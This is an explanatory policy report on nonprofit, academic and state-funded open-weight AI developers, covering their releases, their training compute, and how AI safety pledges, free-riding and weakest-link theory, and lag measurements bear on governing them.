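# Nonprofit, academic and state-funded open model developers and the limits of corporate AI safety pledges

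## Who the noncommercial open developers are and what pledges ask

Noncommercial developers of open AI models train large models, publish them for anyone to download, and get most of their money from philanthropy, university budgets or the state, with little or none from sales. The best known are the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle; EleutherAI, a research group that grew out of an online volunteer project; the Swiss AI Initiative; and two institutions in Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). Most of what they publish is language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude.

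These developers pose a problem for AI governance because governments have relied heavily on voluntary promises from companies to manage the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models available to the public at a given date. A company promises to test its models for dangerous capabilities, set limits in advance, and hold back any model that crosses them. Companies have customers and shareholders who may care whether they keep such a promise, and the largest companies have an industry forum where they can share information. An institute that gives its models away has much less outside pressure and contact with peers. How much this matters depends on whether its models let people do anything they couldn't do without them, and on whether something other than a corporate pledge can govern it.

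### Owners and funders

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up Ai2 as a nonprofit in 2014. Ai2 wrote "We're not here to make profits" in a post on 30 November 2026 announcing a week of releases, which began with Olmicro, five small models for studying how abilities develop during training. It released its flagship family, Olmo 3, on 20 November 2025 and updated it three weeks later as Olmo 3.1. EleutherAI is also a nonprofit, younger than Ai2 and with smaller models. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) date the present open ecosystem in *Apertus* from GPT-J, a 2021 model by people associated with EleutherAI. Ai2 still describes Pythia, EleutherAI's 2023 suite of research models, as the precedent for Olmicro.

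Universities and public consortia form a larger and richer group. MBZUAI established its Institute of Foundation Models in May 2025, with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, and on 3 September 2026 it launched K2 Horizon, six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The owner is a university, but it is not clearly separate from the state. In its launch announcement, MBZUAI (2026) presented the models as the work of "national institutions" and as proof of the UAE's leadership. The Swiss AI Initiative produced Apertus through two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. It did not need to rent computers because CSCS runs Alps, a public machine whose main partition holds 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026). The Apertus team trained on up to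 4,096 of them at once. For the successor, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours over the whole project. Ownership of OpenEuroLLM is spread more widely, across a consortium of European universities, research centres and companies that the European Union co-funds.

TII is a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government. In 2023 its Falcon team trained a 180-billion-parameter model on as many as 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) described this as the largest openly documented training run up to then.

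Nous Research is a borderline case. It publishes open models and shares much of the culture of the groups above, but it has taken venture capital from investors who expect a return, so it counts as a company if developers are classified by who funds them. Meta, Mistral and Nvidia have also published weights while selling products or services, so a model's openness doesn't show whether its developer has customers.

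### What an open release contains

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People who have the file can train the model further, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot take the file back.

Most open releases include only the model's weights. Hernández-Cano and colleagues criticise developers of open-weight models for often revealing very little about their training data beyond the number of tokens (words or fragments of words). A *fully open* model also comes with its data, code and training recipe. The researchers count EleutherAI, Ai2 and LLM360 (the project behind MBZUAI's K2 models) among the few organisations that have released such models.

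The recipe is whatever someone else would need in order to train the model again: the mixture of data, the code, the settings and the order of the steps. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, use the term "model flow" for the same idea and include every intermediate version of the model in it. K2 Horizon is the most extensive example so far. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, lists 380 checkpoints (saved states of the models during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. For the flagship, the recipe runs as follows:

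1. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material, with a change of data mixture partway through.
2. Mid-training on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, in four stages that lengthen the text the model can handle at once from about 32,000 to about 512,000 tokens.
3. Reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's attempts at tasks and training favours the successful ones. The team trained five separate specialists this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and instruction following.
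4. Merging the five into one model by combining their weights, which takes minutes, and then a last round of training on worked demonstrations to fix what the merged model still did badly.

The K2 Team also published the reasons behind its settings, which a competitor would otherwise have to pay to discover. For example, halving the amount of text per training step in tests on three small models cut the final training loss by 2.7% to 5.1%, so the team halved the amount it had planned for the flagship. It also released the programs that generated its roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic pre-training text, and remarked that open releases rarely disclose this part. Outsiders can regenerate the data for the later stages with the published pipelines.

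*Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes one use of such a release. Its developers trained the finished K2 Horizon models further on Arabic. Such training tends to erode what a model already knows, so they mixed K2 Horizon's own mid-training data back in, a technique called replay. If only the weights had been released, they would have had to guess at that data. The average Arabic score rose by 9 to 35 points, depending on the model.

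Licences are a separate matter from disclosure. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* scores access to the weights, the licence, the data and the method separately, then combines the scores on a scale of 0 to 100. Olmo 3, Apertus and K2-V2 (the 2025 predecessor of K2 Horizon) all score 89. They get full marks for their model licences, which allow commercial use without attribution or meaningful limits, and lose points only on the licences of their training data. The European Open Source AI Index's *K2* entry, which covers a model built on K2-V2, lists the code and weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and the datasets as "complicated". Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super, a commercial developer's model, scores 83 on the Openness Index, just below the three noncommercial models.

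### How much computing went into the models

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that a training run uses. It is a rough guide to the scale of a project, and some AI laws use it to decide which models they cover. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

which Ai2's report on an earlier Olmo generation, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), credits to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. The six has a simple origin. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more.

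The word *active* matters for mixture-of-experts models like the K2 Horizon flagship, whose full name is 375B-A23B. Most of its layers contain 192 alternative blocks, and a router picks eight of them for each token, alongside one block that always runs. Each token therefore uses only about 23.6 billion of the model's 376 billion core parameters. According to the published settings, the team processed 33,554,432 tokens per step for 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens, and four mid-training stages bring the total to 17.0 trillion. Training compute is then estimated at 6 × 23.6 billion × 17.0 trillion, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 376 billion parameters by mistake would give 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 16 times too high.

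The table applies the same formula to the flagship models of four developers. The K2-V2 figures come from the K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) and cover pre-training only.

| Model | Owner | Main funder | Licence for the weights | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | TII | Abu Dhabi government | TII's own | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
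| Apertus 70B (2025) | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Swiss public funds | Permissive | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Ai2 | Philanthropy and grants | Permissive | 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 70B (2025) | MBZUAI | Emirati state | Permissive | 70 billion | 12.25 trillion | 5.1 × 10²⁴ |
| K2 Horizon 375B-A23B (2026) | MBZUAI | Emirati state | Apache 2.0 | 375 billion, 23.6 billion active | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

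The Falcon team also called its licence permissive, but TII wrote its own terms for the 180B model, and anyone who wants to offer it as a hosted service needs TII's permission.

Two checks suggest that the estimates are about right. The Apertus team calculated its own figure in more detail and got 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about 7% more than the simple formula gives. For Olmo 3, the estimate can be checked against hardware use. Ai2 ran pre-training for 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and then for 35 days on 1,024. Dividing the estimated operations for that stage by the chip-seconds gives about 300 trillion operations per second per chip. This is roughly 30% of an H100's theoretical maximum, which is believable for a long run with crashes and restarts.

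The formula covers only the main training run. It leaves out small-scale experiments, reinforcement learning, and the computing that other models used to write synthetic text, which must have been considerable for K2 Horizon. Cost estimates have similar omissions. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of Olmo 3 32B at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour, but they note that this covers applying a recipe they had already worked out, not the research that produced it.

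Training compute in the table does not rise steadily with release year. TII used more compute to train Falcon 180B in 2023 than MBZUAI used for its 375B flagship in 2026. MBZUAI's dense 32B model, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens with every parameter active, took about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the flagship. Total parameter count is therefore a poor guide to training compute, and compute is a poor guide to ability across this period because methods improved over those three years.

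### What pledges ask

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is still the fullest statement of what a company promises. The British and South Korean governments announced it on 21 May 2024. Fifteen companies and TII signed at first, and more organisations had joined by February 2025.

AGORA's copy of the text (2024) lists the duties. A signatory assesses the risks of its frontier models, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It sets a threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explains that choice. It describes the safeguards that will keep the risk below that threshold and the steps it will take if they fail. In the extreme case, it does not develop or release the model. It protects unreleased weights against theft, and it publishes all of this in a safety framework, which was due by the AI summit in France in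 February 2025. The signatory chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and faces no penalty for breaking the pledge.

A noncommercial developer could do much of this. Testing before release works the same way for open and closed models, and a threshold written down in advance is arguably more useful to a developer who can't undo a release. But the commitments cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so an institute whose models trail the frontier could sign without taking on any obligations. Safeguards that depend on continuing control, such as monitoring for misuse or withdrawing a model, also don't work on copies that others have downloaded.

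The newest pledge, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (9 November 2026), makes that second problem more serious. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power. No developer can switch off a model that runs on someone else's computer. This follows from publishing weights, so it applies to Mistral's open models exactly as it does to Ai2's, although noncommercial status does affect who would complain.

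### Who may join the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the industry body in which the largest American developers work together on safety. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members and gives the conditions for joining. A member must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, disclose guidelines for evaluating them, and have a review process that can delay or suspend a release. It must also take part in the Forum's work and support it financially for at least three years.

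The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer less than a year behind the best public models would therefore pass the capability test. The membership conditions do not explicitly exclude nonprofits, although they use the term "member firms" throughout.

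Money is probably the harder obstacle. Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. If six members shared that equally, each paid about $500,000, nearly a fifth of Ai2's estimate of the cost of training Olmo 3 32B. That amount is negligible for Google, but a nonprofit lab would be spending a substantial part of the cost of training a model every year for three years.

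Developers outside the Forum have no part in its discussions and also miss some of the safety information its members share. In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share information about attackers, flaws in their models' safeguards, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum publishes papers on testing that anyone can read, but in its guidance on biological risks it recommends keeping some results within trusted expert networks. A developer outside those networks may publish a model with a weakness that six companies already know about.

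### What makes a company keep its word

The pledges carry no penalties, so any pressure to keep them must come from outside the pledges themselves. A business customer can demand evidence of testing and take its contract to a competitor. An investor can value a company less after a scandal or replace its managers. Regulators can bar a product from a market, and people it harms can sue.

It is unclear how well these pressures work on companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that they acted to avoid losing a market. The reviewers still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth", and some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement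 of who decides. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an industry standards body by early 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, which cites The Information. They modelled it on FINRA, which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA has power over brokers because they need its membership to do business with the public. A developer that sells nothing has no comparable reason to obey, and the companies have not yet explained what enforcement powers their body would have.

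Ai2 and EleutherAI have no shareholders and no customers in the ordinary sense. Their money comes from donors and grant-makers instead of investors. They have no sales to lose if a regulator closes a market, although a law that forbade publication would still bind them. They can also be held liable, at least on paper, because a court can order an American nonprofit to pay damages. The usual open licences disclaim responsibility for damage, but this limits claims by people who accepted the licence and does little to stop claims by a bystander who never saw it.

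The university institutes have no investors either, and they deal with customers only indirectly. Amazon's cloud service, Cerebras, Nebius and Compass sell access to K2 Horizon, so the people who pay for the model are those companies' customers. The companies could stop selling it under pressure, but anyone could still download the weights.

Market access seems to be the commercial pressure that still applies most to noncommercial developers. Switzerland is not in the European Union and the Apertus team does not depend on sales, yet Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their data filters to satisfy the data provisions of the EU's AI Act. They left out documents whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs of January 2025 to older web scrapes. They wanted people to be able to build on Apertus lawfully, which shows that a rule can influence developers even when they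 have no revenue at stake. Complying with these copyright and privacy rules meant losing some data. A rule that told them to withhold the weights would go against the purpose of the project, and the Apertus case does not show how they would respond to that.

TII is the furthest from all four pressures. A government owns it, it has no private investors, and a foreign plaintiff might first have to argue about state immunity. Diplomatic pressure is more likely than commercial pressure to hold it to a promise. Nous Research does have investors, but it is not obvious which way they would push. A fund that backed a company because it publishes open models may well see withholding a release as breaking a promise.

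All of these developers have suppliers. Every model in the table ran on Nvidia chips, and TII rented its chips from Amazon, a member of the Frontier Model Forum. A cloud company can attach conditions to a large training run whether or not the customer sells anything. It could not do so for Apertus, which the Swiss trained on their own public supercomputer.

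## What theory says about developers who stay outside an agreement

If AI companies agree to hold back a dangerous capability, everyone it might have harmed benefits, including developers who never joined. Economists call this benefit a public good because one person's share leaves no less for anyone else, and nobody can exclude those who don't contribute. Public goods encourage free-riding. Each developer would like the others to do the holding back, and if they all reason this way, they end up with less restraint than they would all have preferred.

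A government can tax or fine free riders at home, but no authority can do the same to developers in several countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modelled treaties that no third party can enforce, and concluded that they achieve little when many countries share the resource. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, the limit on the number of cooperating countries ranges from below three to above 200, depending on the problem, but cooperation among all 200 or so holds only where the gains from it are small. The limiting factor in that analysis is the difficulty of deterring free riders, and stricter enforcement against members doesn't make them easier to deter.

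The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, deterred countries from staying out. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, describes how it imposed trade sanctions on countries that had not joined once enough others had signed. Anomaly adds that joining cost little because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals that damage ozone. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, bound 38 rich countries and left more than 150 others free to do as they liked. For a developer with no sales, a penalty equivalent to trade sanctions would have to fall on something it needs, such as chips or grants.

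### Weakest links

The amount of a public good doesn't always depend on the total that people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two other rules. If xᵢ is the contribution of party i and X is the amount everyone gets, then

- under the usual rule, X is the sum of all the xᵢ;
- under the weakest-link rule, X = min(xᵢ), the smallest contribution;
- under the best-shot rule, X = max(xᵢ), the largest.

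Dykes are the standard example of a weakest link, since the sea comes in over the lowest stretch. Holding back an AI capability works in much the same way. Once one developer publishes weights with that capability, everyone can get it, even if all the other developers keep waiting.

Oddly, a pure weakest link gives people little reason to free-ride. Someone who builds a low stretch of dyke floods along with the neighbours. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this on volunteers and found the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. The trouble starts when the parties want different amounts. Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology*, gave each party the payoff

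Vᵢ = Bᵢ(Q) − Cᵢ(qᵢ), where Q = min(qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the party's own effort, C is its cost, and B is the benefit the party gets from the shared level Q. Parties need an agreement only if they differ, and the agreement fails unless those who want a higher Q pay those who want a lower one. With the right payments, even an agreement that includes everyone can hold.

Caparrós and Finus assume that every party gains something from a higher Q. This fits a company that publishes open weights and would like the industry to be careful, but gains users while its rivals hold back. It doesn't fit an institute that exists to publish openly and so regards the delay itself as harmful. The company is a free rider, and a penalty or a payment that covers its lost sales might change its choice. The institute disagrees with the members about what is good for the world, so someone would have to persuade it or pay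 it more than its costs.

### A twelve-month delay

Suppose the members of an agreement withhold a capability for 12 months. Commercial open-weight developers outside the agreement match the capability and publish after 4 months, and noncommercial developers do so after 9. Either group would wait the full 12 months if it joined. The overall delay lasts only until the first group releases the capability.

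| Who joins the members | Commercial release | Noncommercial release | Delay achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 4 | Month 9 | 4 months |
| Noncommercial group only | Month 4 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Commercial group only | Month 12 | Month 9 | 9 months |
| Both groups | Month 12 | Month 12 | 12 months |

Binding the commercial group alone gains five months, binding the noncommercial group alone gains none, and binding both gains eight. Averaged over the two orders in which the groups could join, the commercial group contributes 6.5 of the eight months and the noncommercial group 1.5. A negotiator with limited time should therefore begin with the commercial developers and expect the noncommercial ones to become the bottleneck if that succeeds.

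These lags are invented, and the conclusion depends on their order. Outsiders can affect a 12-month agreement only if they are less than a year behind. Noncommercial developers would therefore not matter if they lagged by 14 months, but they would be the first group to constrain the agreement if they lagged by three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind, but it does not separate commercial models from noncommercial ones.

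The two lags in the table may also not be independent. Noncommercial developers learn from commercial open releases and use other companies' models to write training text, as MBZUAI did for K2 Horizon. Suppose they reach month 9 only because they spend five months building on what the commercial group published in month 4. If the commercial group instead waits until month 12, the noncommercial release slips to month 17, and binding the commercial group alone achieves the full delay. Published recipes may shorten the commercial lag too, since proprietary developers frequently adopt techniques that others worked out on open-weight models, according to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

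The assumption that only the lowest level of effort counts is probably too harsh. *Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) models a "weaker link", where effort above the lowest level still brings some benefit, though each addition brings less. If the first open release is hard to run, or few people use it, the members' restraint still prevents some harm after month 4.

### Whether the members would wait at all

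The example assumes that the members will restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called that month for AI companies to do so.

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between zero and one at every moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate *g* below one. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. When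 the risk is high, only restraint is stable.

The model contains no outsiders, but it suggests where they would matter. Risk depends on the most capable developer, and in the restrained equilibrium a firm that has fallen behind races until it catches up. A developer that is behind can therefore go at full speed without raising the risk. Once it catches up, the leader's pause no longer stops the frontier from advancing. The two firms hold back because they would otherwise lose future profits, a threat that has little effect on a developer with no future profits to lose.

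Secrecy also makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms are more tempted to cheat when a new capability stays hidden until deployment, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fully open developers reveal almost everything about their training, but mostly on the day of release, when a response comes too late.

### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

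A developer that cares about the public should be easier to restrain than a firm that cares only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that, in their model, slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms counted society's losses as well as their own. But concern for the public isn't enough when each developer decides alone, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

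They imagine N agents who all want what is best for the world. Any one of them can take a certain action, such as publishing a discovery, and its true value V\* is negative. Each agent estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate comes out positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*). All N refrain with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one acts is

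P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

When several agents can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one determines whether it happens, even if their average estimate of its value is accurate. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If the action's true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the agents' errors, four agents are enough for a roughly 50% chance that at least one takes it.

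If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of wrongly judging an unsafe release to be safe, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This formula assumes that their errors are independent, which is unlikely when developers use the same tests and read the same papers. The next table keeps each developer's error rate at 5% and varies only how the errors are correlated.

| Relation between the developers' errors | Chance of at least one release |
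|---|---|
| Independent | 64% |
| Normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two | 34% |
| Four groups of five, with identical judgements inside each group | 19% |
| Identical for all 20 | 5% |

When developers' errors are correlated, a mistaken release is less likely, but several developers are more likely to err at once. The average number of mistaken releases is the same in every row, at one, and in the last row either nobody errs or all 20 do. Shared judgement can also raise the error rate. If everyone relies on a test that misses some type of danger, each developer's chance of error for that danger may be far above 5%, and their agreement is no reassurance.

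If five of the 20 developers are noncommercial and independent, binding those five alone cuts the chance of a release from 64% to 54%, because the other 15 might all hold back. In the example of the twelve-month delay, binding the noncommercial developers achieved nothing because the commercial group was certain to publish. How much noncommercial developers matter therefore depends on whether the commercial ones are undecided or committed to releasing.

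Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence, demand a larger safety margin when there are more agents, or follow a majority vote or an existing institution. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines.

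The effect of requiring a second opinion depends on how the reviewer is chosen. If a developer may release a model only when at least one of the other 19 also thinks it safe, the chance of a mistaken release falls from 64% to 26%. If each developer is instead assigned one outside reviewer, independent and with the same 5% error rate, the chance falls to about 5%. The first rule is a much weaker check because a developer can keep asking until somebody agrees.

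Conformity has costs too, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that past unilateral action may have done more good than harm. One of their cases is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have refused. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as the stronger part of the argument. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that older societies already suppressed dissent, so a push towards acting alone may have corrected the balance. They think the curse is more dangerous in science now, because modern science rewards originality and being first. The formula can't settle this dispute, because it assumes that the action is harmful. Nor has anyone counted how often developers wrongly judge a release to be safe, and if the error rate were 1% instead of 5%, the 64% would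 fall to 18%.

### What each developer gains by releasing

Let G be what a developer gains by releasing a model now instead of later, q the chance that people trace a serious harm to the release, and L the developer's own loss if they do. A self-interested developer releases now when G is greater than q × L. A penalty discourages this by raising q or L, and a reward for waiting does so by lowering G.

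| Developer | Gain from an early release | Own loss if the release does harm | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Users, contracts, investors' confidence | Profits, share value, damages | Fines tied to revenue, loss of a market, customers who demand tests |
| Nonprofit | Influence on research, a stronger case for the next grant | Grants, reputation, assets up to what it owns | Grants that pay for testing and continue through a delay |
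| University | Priority, citations, students' publications | Standing with peers and public funders | Academic credit dated from submission for review |
| State institute | National prestige, independence from foreign suppliers | Diplomatic standing | Matching restraint by rivals, access to chips or withheld models |

MBZUAI belongs in both of the last two rows.

Liability deters the nonprofit less than the table might suggest, because a court can't collect more than an organisation owns. If there is a 1% chance of a disaster being traced to the developer, a company that would lose $1 billion faces an expected loss of $10 million. A nonprofit with $20 million in assets faces an expected loss of at most $200,000, however large the damages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks, and this applies to companies too. *Open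 Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that private actors have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models, so a nonprofit can't count on industry to supply them.

A nonprofit or university may count harm to the public as its own loss, in which case its loss from a harmful release is already large and a fine adds little. It would then release a dangerous model only by mistake. Independent testing and a reviewer with the power to delay publication should help more than the threat of a fine.

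Whether a reward works depends on when it is offered. Suppose that the members in the delay example value each extra month at 10 units, while the noncommercial group loses 4 units for each month it waits. If the commercial group is already waiting, any payment between 12 and 30 units for the last three months leaves both sides better off. Otherwise, the members would get nothing for their payment. Caparrós and Finus also assume a fixed set of parties. In AI, paying outsiders to wait could attract new outsiders who want the same payment.

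### The case for leaving noncommercial developers alone

An argument against restraining open developers is that their models may add little to risks that already exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a test of *marginal risk*, meaning the extra risk of misuse compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. Anyone who claims that an open model is dangerous has to do six things:

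1. Name the threat, who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how large that risk is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Estimate how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own trial analyses, open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a lot to the risk of sexual images of real people made without consent. Those findings are from early 2024 and are weak evidence about the far more capable models of 2026, but developers still use the method. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's comparison before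 it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On questions about the practical knowledge needed for biological work, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The other open models are a more useful baseline than the closed model, because OpenAI can monitor the closed model and cut off its users.

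The marginal-risk test and the weakest-link model lead to the same conclusion in the delay example. If a commercial developer publishes in month 4, a noncommercial release in month 9 adds little risk, and binding the noncommercial group achieves nothing. If the commercial group waits, the same release in month 9 is the first, and its marginal risk is much larger. Low marginal risk today is therefore a poor reason to exempt noncommercial developers from an agreement that covers everyone else, although it is a good reason not to restrain them alone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) ties the burden on developers to their model's distance from the frontier, with only simplified evaluation and self-governance for models well below it. The framework comes partly from Z.AI, which publishes open weights and has an interest in light rules.

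The test can miss risk that builds up over successive releases, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound even if each looks acceptable. If every release raised the risk by 2% over the previous level, 20 releases would raise it by 49%, though each would pass a 5% limit. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test also doesn't compare risks with benefits, account for the downsides of not releasing, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The recipe in a fully open release needs a separate comparison, which depends on how much the recipe cuts the cost of repeating the training run.

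The other defence of openness rests on its benefits. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the developer of a closed model alone decides what it may do, while anyone can change an open model. Access to weights lets outsiders study a model's internal workings, and access to training data lets them trace the sources of its biases. This argument favours fully open developers such as Ai2 and MBZUAI. Kapoor and colleagues are more cautious about market power, because open models are unlikely to make the market for chips and computing less concentrated.

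The research argument and the power argument lead to different policies. Researchers could do much of their work on a withheld model if its developer gave vetted groups access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release along these lines, and no release at all for a model that can't be released safely. But someone still has to decide who gets access, so tiers do little for people who object to concentrated control.

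Open research could also change whether companies restrain themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, and a pause that begins at distance D above the safety threshold lasts D/g, where g is the rate of safety progress. If D equals six months of frontier progress at full speed and safety advances at half that speed, the pause lasts 12 months. If restrictions on open research slow safety work to 0.4 of frontier speed, the pause lasts 15 months, and members have more reason to give up. If open research raises the rate to 0.6, the pause lasts 10 months. However, the model treats g as fixed, and the same publications might help outsiders catch up sooner. Which effect is larger depends on how much safety research relies on current open models and how much published recipes shorten outsiders' lag, neither of which can be derived from the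 model.

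## Measurements of how far noncommercial models lag the frontier

The twelve-month example assumed that commercial open-weight developers trail the frontier by four months and noncommercial ones by nine. Testers have measured the lag of the best open-weight models, nearly all of them commercial and Chinese, and most recent estimates fall between three and seven months. Those studies don't measure noncommercial developers separately, so their lag has to be estimated from individual models' test scores. K2 Horizon, the strongest general noncommercial model, came out at least six months after a proprietary model of similar capability. Olmo 3.1 was probably more than a year behind.

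### How testers turn scores into months

To measure an open model's lag, testers find the earliest proprietary model that scored at least as well on the same test and count the months between the two release dates. No single test works for long, because the best models soon get nearly everything right. Testers therefore combine many tests into a composite index.

The Intelligence Index, published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, currently averages results from nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Raschka (2026) gives Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, respectively, which average to its official total of 26. Another model could reach 26 with strong science and weak coding. A model's lag on the index may therefore differ from its lag in the particular ability that an agreement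 restricts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has its own scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It fits a statistical model to results from many benchmarks, so it can compare models that took different tests. To estimate the lag, Epoch AI went through every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and did the following:

1. Take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
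2. Redraw the benchmark results at random many times and recalculate all the scores each time, to see how much they depend on chance.
3. Look back through the models that held the overall record, and find the latest date when the record holder was not clearly better than the open model. "Clearly better" means that the open model wins in fewer than 5% of the redraws.
4. Count the days since that date.

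The average lag was four months under a rule that is lenient toward open models, since one that scores lower in 94% of the redraws still counts as having caught up. When Epoch AI required the open model's own score to be higher, the average rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. By score alone, it was ahead of GPT-5, released eight months earlier (150.0, August 2025), but behind Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier (153.5, November 2025). However, its margin of error ran from 148 to 159, a range that included the scores of several newer models.

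Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. It reports that the record has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is roughly seven months of progress. The study is best known for its four-month figure, but six or seven months is a better estimate of how long open models take to fully match proprietary ones.

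### What distorts the estimates

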